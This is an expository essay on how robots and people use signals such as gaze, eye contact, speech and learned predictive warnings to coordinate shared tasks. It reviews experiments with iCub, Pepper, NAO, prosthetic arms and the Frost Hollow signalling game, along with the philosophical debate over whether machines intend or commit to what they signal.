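The more accurate robot's wrong glances nearly doubled people's errors, which shows that they relied on it. But its overall benefit was small. People with the unhelpful robot got about 79 per cent of hard trials right, so a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time was hardly more accurate than they were. People also had to wait nearly five seconds for the robot's glance before they could act. A robot's gaze should help more when the robot has information about something that the person can't see.

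People also compare a robot's gaze with what they expect it to do. In a second experiment, 39 people stood opposite iCub with two bottles between them. They heard a request, such as one for a drink, and then lights under the table showed which bottle held juice and which held fabric softener. The robot looked at one bottle, and a letter appeared briefly beneath one of the two.

When the robot looked at the bottle that suited the request, people identified a letter under it 41 milliseconds faster than one under the other bottle. When the request was irrelevant to both bottles, the advantage was 22 milliseconds. When the robot looked at the wrong bottle, people did not follow its gaze. The letters appeared equally often in each place, so people were not simply learning where to look. Perez-Osorio and colleagues measured people's responses to the letter, not how smoothly the robot then handed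 over a bottle, so it is uncertain whether the robot's gaze improved the handover.

Industrial robots usually have no face, but engineers can add one. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026), people predicted where a robot arm would move while it displayed eyes, arrows or nothing. In both of the paper's studies, reliable eyes drew people's gaze to the target sooner and helped them predict faster. People temporarily became slower when the arm did not go where the eyes or arrows had indicated. A gaze display therefore has to match the robot's actual plan, even when the plan changes at the last moment.

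### When speech or the task hides the cue

A robot's gaze may add nothing if the robot also speaks. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026), ten people played a word game with NAO, a small humanoid robot whose replies came from a language model. The player and the robot had to agree on which words on a board matched a clue. In one round the robot mostly looked at the player's face, and in another it mostly looked at the board. When the robot suggested a word, players took an average of 1,383 milliseconds to look at that word in the first case and 1,378 in the second.

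The result is weaker evidence against gaze than it first appears. Individual times varied by well over a second, so a test with ten players could not reliably detect a saving of a few hundred milliseconds. More importantly, the robot turned its head towards the board in general. If the board has 20 words, a player who hears "eagle" and sees the robot look at the board still has 20 places to search, whereas a look at the left half would leave only ten. Pepper's head movements narrowed the search in this way, and they helped even though Pepper also named every ingredient aloud.

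How much speech masks the effect of gaze should also depend on timing. In Boucher's game, the informer's gaze reached the cube before she had said where it was. Speech should mask the effect most when the words come first and already identify the object, and less when they are vague or when the listener knows an object's name but not where to find it.

A demanding task can make gaze either more useful or harder to notice. Perez-Osorio's participants relied on the robot more when their own choice was difficult, but they had to wait for its gaze before acting. The people playing with NAO had to read the board, think of associations and hold a conversation in a non-native language. Rüppel and colleagues suggest that this effort kept their eyes on the words and that the robot's head movements may not have been noticeable enough.

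The sandwich experiment supports the idea that people have to notice a cue for it to help. Afterwards, 42 per cent of participants (52 per cent of the older group and 30 per cent of the younger one) said they had seen no difference between the two versions of Pepper. The head movements had no significant effect on these participants' times. Some of them may have noticed the movements and forgotten, but a designer should not assume that a small cue works on people who are unaware of it.

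### Taking turns in conversation

A voice system has to judge when the other person has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence, but people also pause mid-sentence. If the wait is too short, the system interrupts, and if it is too long, the conversation drags. The NAO robot used a method called Voice Activity Projection to reduce the delay. A model trained on recorded conversations predicts who will speak next, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a long silence.

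*Does a robot's gaze aversion affect human gaze aversion?* notes that a speaker who pauses can also use her eyes, looking away to keep her turn or at her partner to give it up. NAO's players showed a slight hint of this. During the last fifth of a remark, they looked at the robot 26.7 per cent of the time if they were asking it to confirm something and 20.8 per cent if they were not, but the difference was not significant. Even if the difference is real, a robot could not safely treat every glance as an invitation to speak, because players often looked at it when they weren't asking it to confirm anything.

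Short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm" let a listener show that she is following without taking the turn from the speaker. In the picture-description games that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied, a partner had to accept a description before the pair could move on, and saying "mm-hm" takes little effort. Rüppel and colleagues left these brief sounds out of the speech they analysed, so their game doesn't show whether acknowledgements helped the players coordinate.

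A machine can easily acknowledge a speaker at the right moment without understanding them. The speaker may then carry on as if it had understood and discover the mistake much later. It is safer for the machine to repeat the important detail. When a worker asks the assembly robot in *GEAR* (Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) for a part, it names aloud the part it has chosen before fetching it, so she can tell immediately whether it is the right one. This takes longer than saying "mm-hm", but less time than fetching the wrong part.

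### Robots that read a person's gaze

The worker in that experiment wore glasses that tracked her eyes, so she didn't have to name the part. The robot fetched whatever she looked at steadily. People normally look at an object about 0.6 seconds before they grasp it, so their gaze is a useful cue to what they need next. But they also look at objects to inspect or compare them, and a robot that reacted to every glance would keep fetching parts that nobody wanted. The system therefore averaged the worker's gaze over the previous 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to ignore passing glances.

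Thirty people used both this system and a touchscreen with pictures of the parts. Half assembled two sets of gears, and the other half assembled one set and fastened screws. For the people who fastened screws, average scores on a workload questionnaire fell from 26.2 with the touchscreen to 16.3 with gaze. For the others, the fall was not significant. Neither group finished significantly faster. Sixteen people preferred gaze and 14 preferred the touchscreen, which was more familiar and didn't require people with poor eyesight to take off their own glasses.

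Shahid and colleagues have better evidence that gaze control saves effort than that it saves time. Gaze control also turns looking into a signal. When a worker holds her gaze on a part because she knows the robot will fetch it, she is using a signal whose meaning the designers fixed in advance.

People may not find such a rule obvious. *Gaze detection as a social cue to initiate natural human-robot collaboration* describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to trigger a robot's behaviour with a certain sequence of gaze, without being told the sequence. They tried talking and pointing before they succeeded. The researchers took this success as a sign that the interaction was natural, but participants who had to try several methods were at least partly discovering the rule by trial and error.

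Gaze is easier to use when it completes what a person says. In another experiment described there, a robot that followed the user's gaze while they sorted objects together sped up the work and needed fewer clarifications. *A Multimodal Agentic AI Framework for Intuitive Human–Robot Collaboration* applies the same idea to timber assembly. The pile contains many similar pieces of wood, so the worker looks at the one she wants while asking the robot for it. Because she asks aloud, the robot doesn't have to guess whether her glance was meant as an instruction.

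### Faster, or better liked?

People do not always prefer the cues that help them act sooner. Moon and colleagues asked each participant to compare two handovers. The robot that looked at the handover spot made people reach much sooner than the one that looked at the ground, but was preferred by only 17 votes to 15. The robot that also looked up at the person won by 19 to 13 against the one that looked at the ground and by 21 to 11 against the one that looked only at the spot. None of these preferences was significant at the usual threshold.

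*Impacts of Robot Head Gaze on Robot-to-Human Handovers* (2015) found that people did not reach sooner when the robot shifted its gaze between the handover spot and their face, but they thought this communicated the timing better than a steady gaze. They also found the robot more likeable when it looked at their face.

In Kompatsiari's experiments, eye contact with the robot raised people's average rating of how engaged they felt, from 5.8 to 7.1 when the robot's gaze was uninformative and from 5.7 to 6.1 when it was usually misleading and people had stopped following it. People who felt more engaged did not follow the robot's gaze more, so ratings of engagement are a risky substitute for measuring how well the shared work goes.

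When people report feeling noticed by a robot, they seem to be doing more than giving polite answers on a questionnaire. *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds* found that eye contact with NAO made people sweat slightly more and increased activity in the muscles used for smiling. A robot can also show interest by responding to where someone looks. Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska (2018), in *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, found that when an on-screen iCub usually looked at the object a person had just chosen, people looked back at the robot faster and liked it more.

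People found their ingredients sooner when the robot Pepper moved its head to point to something they needed. They also rated the robot as more competent and warmer when it did this, and 78.5 per cent of those who stated a preference chose the version that moved its head.

To speed up shared work, then, a robot should look at the object or place that matters next, early enough for its partner to use the information. The evidence that gaze improves accuracy is weaker, because wrong glances cancelled out most of the benefit in Perez-Osorio's sorting task. Eye contact mostly improves how people feel about the robot, and a deliberate delay gets their attention but slows the handover.

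Making a robot's eyes move more naturally is a separate problem. In *Eye, Robot*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot face on recordings of people. The face reproduced their eye and head movements with about an eightieth of the squared error of a fixed rule that also moved both, but the study did not test whether people found the result more natural. For shared work, it matters more that the robot looks at the right object at the right moment, which Pepper did even though its eyes can't move.

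## Must a machine mean something for its signals to work?

A robot can copy Ana's eye contact and her glance at the door simply because a programmer wrote those movements into it. This suggests an argument:

1. Ostensive communication requires an intention to communicate.
2. A machine may have no such intention.
3. So a robot that makes eye contact and then glances at a door may only be imitating ostensive communication.

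The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises can be disputed. Even if the conclusion is true, an imitation might work as well as the real thing.

### Does communication need an intention?

On Grice's view, the first premise is true almost by definition, because to communicate is to openly intend to get something across. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, point out that Gricean accounts seem to require complicated reasoning about other people's thoughts even for basic conversation. Young children don't appear capable of this reasoning, yet they communicate, which makes Grice's view hard to accept. A Gricean could reply that children start with simpler intentions. This reply wouldn't help much with machines, since a toddler who points at a biscuit clearly wants something from the adult, while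 a machine may not want anything.

Another approach is to define communication by the commitments it creates. Geurts (2019), in *Communication as commitment sharing*, argues that people who communicate are above all negotiating commitments, and that every speech act creates a commitment from the speaker to the hearer. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, contrasts this with intentionalism, the view that performing a speech act means acting with a communicative intention. Suppose Ana says to Ben, "I'll take the heavy end", while thinking about lunch. An intentionalist would ask what she intended to communicate. On Geurts's account, Ben can hold her to what she said regardless of what she was thinking.

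Signalling games require even less. Skyrms's urn learners reach a perfect code for two doors without intending or promising anything. This seems to be enough for a code that both partners already use, such as a turn signal. But Ben couldn't have understood Ana's name-badge gesture this way, because it had no history. He had to ask why a helpful colleague would make it. With a new signal, the receiver has to treat the sender as if it had an intention. The receiver's reasoning is likely to give the right answer only if the sender selected the signal to suit what the receiver needs to know, which a machine could do by calculation.

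### Is a machine trying to tell anyone anything?

Chater argues that language models aren't trying to communicate. In his view, people communicate to get a message across to someone in a particular situation, which is different from producing sequences of words. He also points to GPT-3's nonsensical answers, such as that the sun has one eye.

Such answers show that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of the world, but not whether it was trying to communicate. A confused person may still be trying hard to communicate, and an encyclopedia without mistakes isn't trying to do anything. Chater expected his argument to apply to GPT-4 and later models too, and it might, but mistakes are the wrong kind of evidence for it.

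A more useful test is whether a machine chooses a signal for its effect on a particular partner's beliefs, and changes the signal if the partner misunderstands. The robot arm that Liu and colleagues built for shared control partly passes, because it favours movements that reveal its estimate of the user's goal. This preference works rather like an informative intention. But the robot has no counterpart to a communicative intention, because its calculation doesn't include whether the user realises that the movement is for them.

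Someone working with the robot can learn from its movement if the robot would have moved differently had it guessed differently. For that person, this matters more than whether the process behind the movement counts as an intention. A philosopher could still insist that no calculation is an intention, and the robot's behaviour couldn't prove her wrong.

### Answering a character

People often respond to robots socially even though they know the robots are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain this by comparing robots to puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. On their account, people see the machinery, take it as a depiction of a character, and pretend they are dealing with that character.

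Clark and Fischer describe a robot called Smooth that brought water to three Danish adults. When it said "Cheers!", one of them, Beth, lifted her glass and answered, although Smooth had no arms to raise a glass. She then spoke to her friends in Danish, a language Smooth hadn't used, which would have been very rude if Smooth had been a person. Clark and Fischer's account explains both reactions by saying that Beth joined in the pretence for a moment and then stopped.

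Clark and Fischer report that 97 per cent of participants in one experiment returned a robot's greeting. In the lobby of a concert hall, 78 per cent of people returned Smooth's greeting, and in a laboratory only 40 per cent returned a robotic wheelchair's. The robots and settings differed too much to show why the rates varied, but a designer can't assume that everyone will respond to a social cue.

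Clark and Fischer's proposal drew many published replies. In *People treat social robots as real social agents* (2023), Eng, Chi and Gray argue that the idea of depiction matters little once someone is face to face with a robot. They cite an experiment in which people who had to switch off a robotic cat bargained with it and apologised when it pleaded with them. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer answer that depictions produce real emotions too, as when people cry at a film. People's reactions to the cat therefore fit both accounts. Beth's sudden switch to Danish is harder to explain if she took Smooth for a real social agent.

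Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, separate the claim that robots are depictions from the claim that people think of them as depictions. Either could be true without the other. Another reply, *Who's there depicting identity in interaction*, argues that people also depict social roles when they deal with each other. If so, depiction alone doesn't distinguish a robot receptionist from a human one.

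The proposal also fits robots with faces better than it fits signals in general. Ben can understand a turn signal without imagining a character who is turning. Clark and Fischer deny that a pedestrian and a driverless car interact socially, because each only predicts what the other will do. But they still have to settle who goes first, and a signal could help them do that even if no one imagines a character.

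### The same glance with a different story behind it

If people respond only to what a machine does, their beliefs about who or what controls it should make no difference. Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues tested this in *I See What You Mean* (2012), using photographs of a woman and a robot. The face looked to one side or straight ahead, and then participants identified a letter that appeared on the left or right. The gaze didn't predict where the letter would be. Even so, people responded 14 milliseconds faster when the woman had looked towards the letter than when she had looked away from it. For the robot, the difference was 5 milliseconds.

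The researchers then showed the same photographs to two new groups and changed only the description. When they told people that a human controlled the robot's eyes, the effect of its gaze was 15 milliseconds. When they described the woman as a mannequin, the effect of her gaze was 4 milliseconds.

In *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information* (2014), Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues showed every participant the same robot face in two sessions. When participants believed a human controlled its eyes, they responded to a letter 3 milliseconds faster if the robot had looked towards it. When they believed the eye movements were pre-programmed, they showed no reliable benefit. An early brain response, about a tenth of a second after the letter appeared, followed the same pattern. Beliefs therefore seem to affect how people process what they see, although a 3-millisecond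 difference would hardly matter in a joint task such as carrying a table. *Can the robot "see" what I see?* notes that arrows can direct attention too, so following a robot's gaze doesn't prove that someone regards it as a social agent.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 125 people who watched a virtual character look at blocks. Participants had to decide whether the character was asking for a block or just inspecting them. For half of the experiment, they believed that its gaze came from recordings of human eye movements, and for the other half that an AI had generated it. The table shows how often they gave the character a block.

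| What the character did | "Human" gaze | "AI" gaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked at three different blocks | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| Looked at one block twice, without eye contact | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| Made eye contact between looks at two different blocks | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Made eye contact between two looks at the same block | 97.3% | 98.3% |

Hechler and colleagues suggest that believing an ambiguous gaze came from a human made people more likely to see it as a request. The evidence is thin, because the differences in the two ambiguous cases were about one percentage point and neither was significant on its own. Eye contact had a far larger effect, raising the overall rate of giving from 51 to 87 per cent.

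The researchers suggest that people may now see less of a gap between humans and AI than they used to, but the two descriptions were also more alike than those in the 2012 experiment. Participants knew throughout that the character was artificial, and even the "human" version involved only recorded eye movements, not a person controlling its gaze. When participants compared the two versions directly, they still rated the supposedly human one as a better and more natural communicator, although both had behaved identically.

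Beliefs about a partner can also change how people signal back. Caruana, Spirou and Brock (2017), in *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions*, had 48 students search for a burglar with an on-screen partner. Whoever found him had to make eye contact and then look at the right house. Half of the students believed that a man called Alan was controlling the partner from the next room, while the others knew it was a computer program. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

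However, students who believed in Alan seemed more inclined to look back at the house before their partner had made eye contact. They did this more often than in a version of the task that used symbols instead of the partner's gaze, and the increase was larger than among the students who knew about the program. The partner ignored these early signals, so the students had to repeat them. They found their partner more cooperative than the other group did, but the task less intuitive. Caruana and colleagues think these students expected a person to realise what they had found without waiting for eye contact. Someone who believes a robot has a mind may similarly leave out a signal that the robot needs.

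### What a signal commits a machine to

Ana will lift her end of a heavy table only if she expects her partner to lift the other. According to Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, a commitment in the strict sense arises when one person assures another that she will do something and the other openly acknowledges the assurance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty that he'll feed the cat, and it becomes common ground that he has committed himself to doing so.

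A robot may be unable to commit itself in this sense. Keeping a commitment can mean resisting a more attractive option, but a robot does whatever its program ranks highest. Even a robot programmed to rank keeping promises highest seems to act on its programming rather than its promise. Michael and Salice leave the question open and ask instead when people feel or act as if a commitment exists. In their terms, Ana has a sense that her partner is committed if she expects him to do his part because her goal depends on it.

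A person can feel obliged or let down without a promise, or even a human partner. Michael and Salice imagine a man who picks up a ball while tidying the living room. His dog runs over, and he feels obliged to play fetch. Someone whose phone battery dies just when he needs an address may feel that the phone has let him down.

Eye contact can strengthen such expectations. Michael and Salice cite an experiment in which four-year-olds could win a small prize alone or a better one if another player also tried for it. The children were far more likely to try for the better prize after making eye contact with the other player. Michael and Salice suggest that robots could use eye contact in the same way.

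A machine's commitments depend on what its signals lead people to expect. A turn signal commits a robot to turning. Eye contact suggests that it has detected someone, and a glance elsewhere straight afterwards suggests that the person should look there too. Even an acknowledgement creates an obligation, which is why Ben, in Chater's conference example, had to hold up his pack as well as smile. A robot that says "okay" when someone tells it to stop should likewise stop or explain why it can't.

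### When the robot looks one way and goes another

Suppose Ana and a robot are carrying a table together. The robot meets her eyes and looks at the garden door, so she shifts her weight towards the garden, but the robot then heads for the kitchen. If she had guessed its direction from the hum of its motors, the mistake would have been hers. But the eye contact gave her good reason to think that the glance was a signal to her, so she had more right to rely on it than on the hum.

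A person may lose trust in a robot and still follow its gaze. In an experiment that Michael and Salice describe, people saw some faces that reliably looked towards the place where an object was about to appear, and others that reliably looked away from it. People followed the unhelpful faces just as much as the helpful ones, but rated the unhelpful faces as less trustworthy, as if those faces had broken an implicit commitment. In Kompatsiari's experiment with iCub, by contrast, people showed no sign of following a usually misleading gaze after eye contact. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people will learn to ignore a bad cue.

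A robot's face can mislead people even if the robot always goes where it looks. Clark and Fischer point out that the Nao robot has cameras in its mouth and forehead, and that its "ears" are loudspeakers. Someone who follows its eyes to check whether it can see a dog is checking the wrong part of the robot. Its head could also turn towards someone by chance and make them think it had noticed them. A robot should therefore make eye contact only when its sensors have detected the person.

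When a robot's signal misleads people, they can hold someone to account without deciding whether the robot meant it. Clark and Fischer compare a robot to a bakery assistant. If she cheats a customer, the customer may blame her but will hold the bakery legally responsible. Likewise, if a robot dented someone's car, the owner would seek damages from the people responsible for the robot. Combined with Geurts's account, this suggests that a robot's signal can commit the company behind it even if the robot can't commit itself.

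It may be hard to tell who is responsible for a robot's signals, since it could be the manufacturer, the programmers and the owner together, and people who meet the robot can't see who controls it. People may also be less inclined to complain about a robot that seems to have feelings. Eng and colleagues cite a study at a hotel staffed entirely by robots, in which guests forgave service failures more readily when they thought the robots could feel. A company that made its robot more lifelike could therefore receive fewer complaints about a misleading signal that the company ought to fix.

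## Can a machine start from a fixed signalling rule and adapt from there?

People can learn to rely on a signal if a designer fixes exactly when the machine sends it, but the rule may not suit every user or place. If the machine and its user had to work out a code from nothing, they might make many mistakes first, as the urn learners did. In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) studied a middle course that they call Pavlovian signalling. The machine learns to predict something that matters to its partner, and a fixed rule turns the prediction into a signal.

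### From a prediction to a buzz

The name comes from Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell meant food and began to salivate before the food arrived. The dogs had to learn the prediction, but they already had the response. Pavlovian signalling works in a similar way:

1. The machine learns from experience to predict an event, such as a gust of wind.
2. When the prediction crosses a threshold that the designer has set, the machine sends a token. In the main experiments this is a single bit, with 1 for "soon" and 0 for "not soon".
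3. The receiver learns what to do about the token, such as taking shelter when a handheld controller buzzes.

The machine follows a pre-established rule, sending its token, a buzz, only when a certain prediction crosses a certain threshold. The receiver doesn't need to know this rule, because the receiver's half of the code can emerge through use, as they learn what usually follows a buzz.

### Predicting the wind

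In the Frost Hollow game, a player stands in a clearing and collects heat from a sunbeam at its centre. When she has enough heat, she exchanges it for a point. Every so often a cold wind blows and takes any heat she is carrying, unless she has sheltered near the trees. The trees are several steps away, so she has to set off before the wind starts. A second agent, the signaller, can only predict the wind and send her a token.

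The signaller uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction with the help of the next one. In its simplest form, the update is

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + *α*[*C* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)].

Here *V* is the prediction, *C* is the quantity the signaller adds up, *γ* is the weight on the next prediction, and the learning rate *α* sets how much of the error in brackets to correct. The version in the experiments also adjusted predictions from earlier steps, which speeds up learning.

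Pilarski and colleagues compared two kinds of prediction:

- The accumulating prediction estimates how much wind is coming and gives more weight to wind that is close. *C* is 1 if the wind blows on the next step and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is 0.9. The prediction rises as the wind approaches, and the signaller sends a 1 when it exceeds 2.05.
- The countdown prediction estimates how many steps remain until the wind. *C* is always 1, and *γ* is 1 in calm weather and 0 when the wind blows, which ends the count. The signaller sends a 1 when the prediction is 3 or less.

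Suppose the wind blows for two steps in every ten, all predictions start at 0 and *α* is 0.5. (The experiments used lower rates, such as 0.1.) One step before the first gust, the error in the accumulating prediction is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the prediction rises to 0.5. Two steps before the second gust, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the prediction at that step rises to 0.23. With each gust, the signaller learns to predict the wind one step earlier.

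The countdown prediction two steps before the first gust has an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and also rises to 0.5. Before the second gust, its error is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it rises to 1.

| Steps before the wind | Accumulating, after three gusts | Accumulating, fully learned | Countdown, after three gusts | Countdown, fully learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 1.91 | 1.50 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.13 | 1.50 | 4 |
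| 3 | 0.10 | 2.36 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.63 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.92 | 0.88 | 1 |

After full learning, the accumulating prediction gives four steps' warning and the countdown gives three, which is just enough to reach shelter. At first, the accumulating prediction is too low to trigger a warning, while the countdown is below its threshold and so warns all the time. In the simulations with regular wind, the accumulating signaller gave consistent warnings after about 200 steps, and both predictions had settled by about 500.

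### When the player is another machine

In the first experiments, the player was a reinforcement learner moving along a row of seven locations. It could detect its location, its heat, the wind and the token, but had to learn what to do about the token. The researchers ran each combination of player and signaller 30 times, for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The gaps between gusts were regular, random or slowly drifting.

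In the main version of the game, players without a signaller earned nothing. Most players with a learning signaller earned points consistently, whatever the wind pattern. Players often did best with a signaller that had perfect foresight, so better predictions would still have helped.

A signal can also hurt performance. When the researchers lowered the amount of heat needed for a point, a player in regular wind could earn points just by staying in the sun. Players who received perfect warnings then did worse than players who received none. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore information is harder than learning without it.

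### When the player is a person

The researchers also built the clearing in virtual reality, where the player physically walked between the sunbeam and the shelter. The wind came roughly every 20 seconds. Filling the heat gauge took about 27 seconds in the sun, so the player usually had to leave the sunbeam and come back. One controller vibrated during the wind, and the other buzzed when the signaller predicted it. Birdsong and other sounds made it harder to count the seconds.

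Because Covid restrictions prevented the researchers from recruiting anyone outside the team, their only participant was a colleague, a 40-year-old man who knew how the signallers worked. He played 90 five-minute trials without seeing the order of the conditions, and the signaller started learning from scratch in each one. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (2022), a companion paper, describes the findings as preliminary.

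He played without a signaller or with one of two signallers that represented time differently. The first had a fine clock, with a separate interval for every half-second since the last gust. The second had a coarse clock, whose intervals grew longer as time passed, so only a few covered the period around the next gust.

In regular wind, the coarse signaller gave reliably useful warnings after two gusts, while the fine one took six or seven. The participant nearly always waited for the coarse signaller's buzz before leaving the sun, but often left before the fine one's. He sometimes risked staying after the buzz to finish filling his gauge. On 14 occasions he earned a point between the buzz and the wind, 13 of them with the coarse signaller. This may show trust, but the coarse signaller also gave him more warning than he needed, so he had time to stay longer.

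Neither signaller significantly changed his score. In regular wind, he was caught less often with either signaller than with none. In random wind, only the coarse signaller helped him avoid being caught, and he also spent less time collecting heat when he had it. He seems to have played more cautiously.

His notes describe uses of the buzz the designers had not planned. Sometimes he kept counting in his head and used the buzz to check his count. At other times he let his mind wander, realised with some panic that he had forgotten to count, and was relieved when the buzz came. He also learned how long the wind usually took to arrive after a buzz.

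### Why the coarse clock suited the person

Each interval of the coarse clock lasts longer, so the signaller can correct the same prediction many times during a single gust. It therefore learns quickly but can't predict the wind's timing as precisely. Machine players did better with the fine clock when the wind was regular, and about equally well with either clock when it varied.

Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the person benefited more from the coarse signaller because he could learn how it behaved. But practice time may explain much of the difference. The researchers compared the machine players after millions of steps, by which time a slow start hardly mattered, while the person had a new signaller every five minutes. A machine player that stopped learning equally early might also have done better with the coarse signaller.

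### Building up communicative capital

Someone who wears an artificial arm has months or years to get to know it. Mathewson, Parker and colleagues (2022) argue in *Communicative capital* that the wearer and the arm can use this time to build a shared resource. Communicative capital is the knowledge, conventions and predictions about each other that eventually let partners do more together than either could alone. It resembles personal common ground, although the machine's share may consist only of learned predictions.

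Suppose Ana's artificial arm has a moving wrist, elbow and hand, but her muscles provide only enough signals to control one joint at a time. With ordinary switching, she has to go through the joints in a fixed order. With adaptive switching, the arm learns which joint she usually wants next and offers that one first. Another version switches joints by itself and plays a sound when it does. In experiments with this version, people often began to move the next joint before they heard the sound. Experts needed fewer manual switches than novices, and people who understood how the arm learned tended to act in ways that helped it learn.

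Mathewson and colleagues also imagine a machine that starts with only one agreed signal, the user's approval. It learns which actions earn approval, and the user can then teach it simple commands and build more complex ones from them. They compare this partnership to the one between a guide dog and its owner, who both need training. The dog must be able to disobey when it detects danger, and the owner has to know what that refusal means.

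The idea is currently hard to test. Mathewson and colleagues draw a partnership's capacity as a curve that rises with both partners' abilities, but they don't specify the units. They suggest that a user's gaze may show how well she can predict the arm, which could be a partial measure.

### A warning before contact

Most of this work concerns signals from the user to the arm, but *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024) tested signals from the arm to the user. Five people without amputations used a joystick to swing a robotic arm back and forth inside a box, coming as close to each wall as they could without hitting it hard. They wore a blindfold and listened to music so that they could not see or hear the arm. In the first condition, they had no feedback. In the second, a sleeve vibrated when the load on the arm's motor was high, which meant the arm was already touching a wall. In the third,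 the sleeve vibrated when the machine predicted a high load within roughly the next half-second.

The average load was significantly lower with predictive vibration than in either other condition. Vibration on contact did not help significantly, perhaps because it came too late. But everyone tried predictive vibration last, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

### When a useful warning erases itself

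The machine in that experiment learned only during a training session. If it had kept learning, each successful warning would have removed the contact it needed to learn from. Suppose it predicts a load of 600 near the wall and warns the user above 400. The user stops in time, the motor registers no load, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction can fall to 540. After four successful warnings it is down to 394, which is below the threshold, so the machine doesn't warn the user the next time and the arm hits the wall. The signaller in Frost Hollow doesn't have this problem, because the wind still blows when the player has taken shelter.

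Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023), in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, looked for a way to prevent this forgetting. They expected off-policy learning to help. This method learns what would happen if the user acted differently, for example by continuing towards the wall. But the arm still forgot, partly because the method learned from fewer of the arm's movements.

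Basing the warning on the machine's prediction for a position slightly further ahead was simpler and worked better. The arm would not reach that position if the user stopped in time, so a successful stop should leave the prediction for it unchanged. When a program controlled the arm, looking two positions ahead prevented all contact after the first touch on each side. The same distance still allowed repeated contacts with a human user, who moved less regularly and needed time to react. Looking four positions ahead left only one late contact. Only one person took part, but the result suggests that a setting that works for a program may not leave enough margin for a person.

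### Starting with no agreed code

Pavlovian signalling keeps the sender's rule fixed. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) let both sides change. Their method starts with a random interface between the user's commands and the machine's actions. The user tries to do something with it, the method scores and adjusts the interface, and the user tries again. The method receives no information about the task or whether the user has succeeded.

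The score is the mutual information between the user's command *x* and the change from one state *s* to the next, *s*′:

*I* = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *s*, *s*′).

*H*(*x*) measures how varied the commands are. The second term measures how uncertain an observer remains about the command after seeing what happened. Suppose a user presses one of two keys equally often to move a cursor. If each key always moves the cursor in its own direction, an observer can tell from the movement which key was pressed, and the score is 1 bit. If the cursor goes the wrong way one time in ten, the score is 0.53 bits, and if it moves at random, the score is 0.

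Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive. Across 540,000 recorded examples, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well people did their tasks. That makes it useful but far from perfect, and one reason may be the formula itself. If every key on a keyboard types a different letter, you can always tell from the letter which key was pressed, however confusing the layout. The second term is then zero, so the score depends only on how varied the keypresses are.

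Twelve people used the method to control a cursor with a mouse whose movements the researchers had altered. After less than 30 minutes of training, they reached their targets faster than with a random interface. One of the researchers also learned to play a simple spacecraft-landing game with hand gestures. Half an hour of training may be acceptable for a device that someone will use for years, if mistakes during training do no harm.

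### Starting with ready-made messages

A machine can avoid most of that delay by using words people already know. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Cooperating with Machines* with an algorithm called S#, which played repeated games where the players' interests partly conflicted. S# learns which of its strategies earn enough against a particular partner. Each strategy comes with preset messages that tell the partner what S# plans to do, much as designers can now give a language model its conventions as text. S# also favours strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal.

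Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 participants. In the last, 66 people played three games with each other or with the algorithm S#, without knowing which. When players could send messages, chosen from the same set of 19, mutual cooperation doubled, both between people and between people and S#. Without messages, people and S# cooperated about as often as people did with each other, so S#'s strategies alone did not raise cooperation above the human level.

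Pairs of S# players cooperated more than pairs of people did. The researchers attribute this to people's habits of breaking promises and abandoning cooperation after it had begun to work. S# usually did what it had announced, because its messages came from the strategy it was following. So its partners could learn to rely on what it announced, even as it adapted its strategy to them.

### What a changing signal costs the user

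The timing of a signal can change even when its threshold is fixed. In the worked example, the accumulating prediction at first crosses its threshold one step before the wind, too late for the player to shelter. It gives four steps' warning only after more gusts. A player who has learned to run as soon as she feels the buzz may then leave the sun too early, until she notices that the buzz now comes sooner.

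A richer signal may take even longer to learn. When Pilarski and colleagues replaced the single bit with longer codes in preliminary tests, machine players seemed to learn more slowly but score higher in the end. People also have to track how the machine is changing while doing their own part, which Mathewson and colleagues say can add considerably to their mental load.

Parker measured part of this drawback with 16 people, who wore an artificial hand controlled by their arm muscles and tried to move soft cups across a table without crushing them. Everyone first worked without warnings. Then eight people heard a warning when their grip passed a fixed limit, and the other eight heard one when the machine predicted that their grip would pass it. The second group's machine had no learned predictions at first, so it failed to predict the first few crushes.

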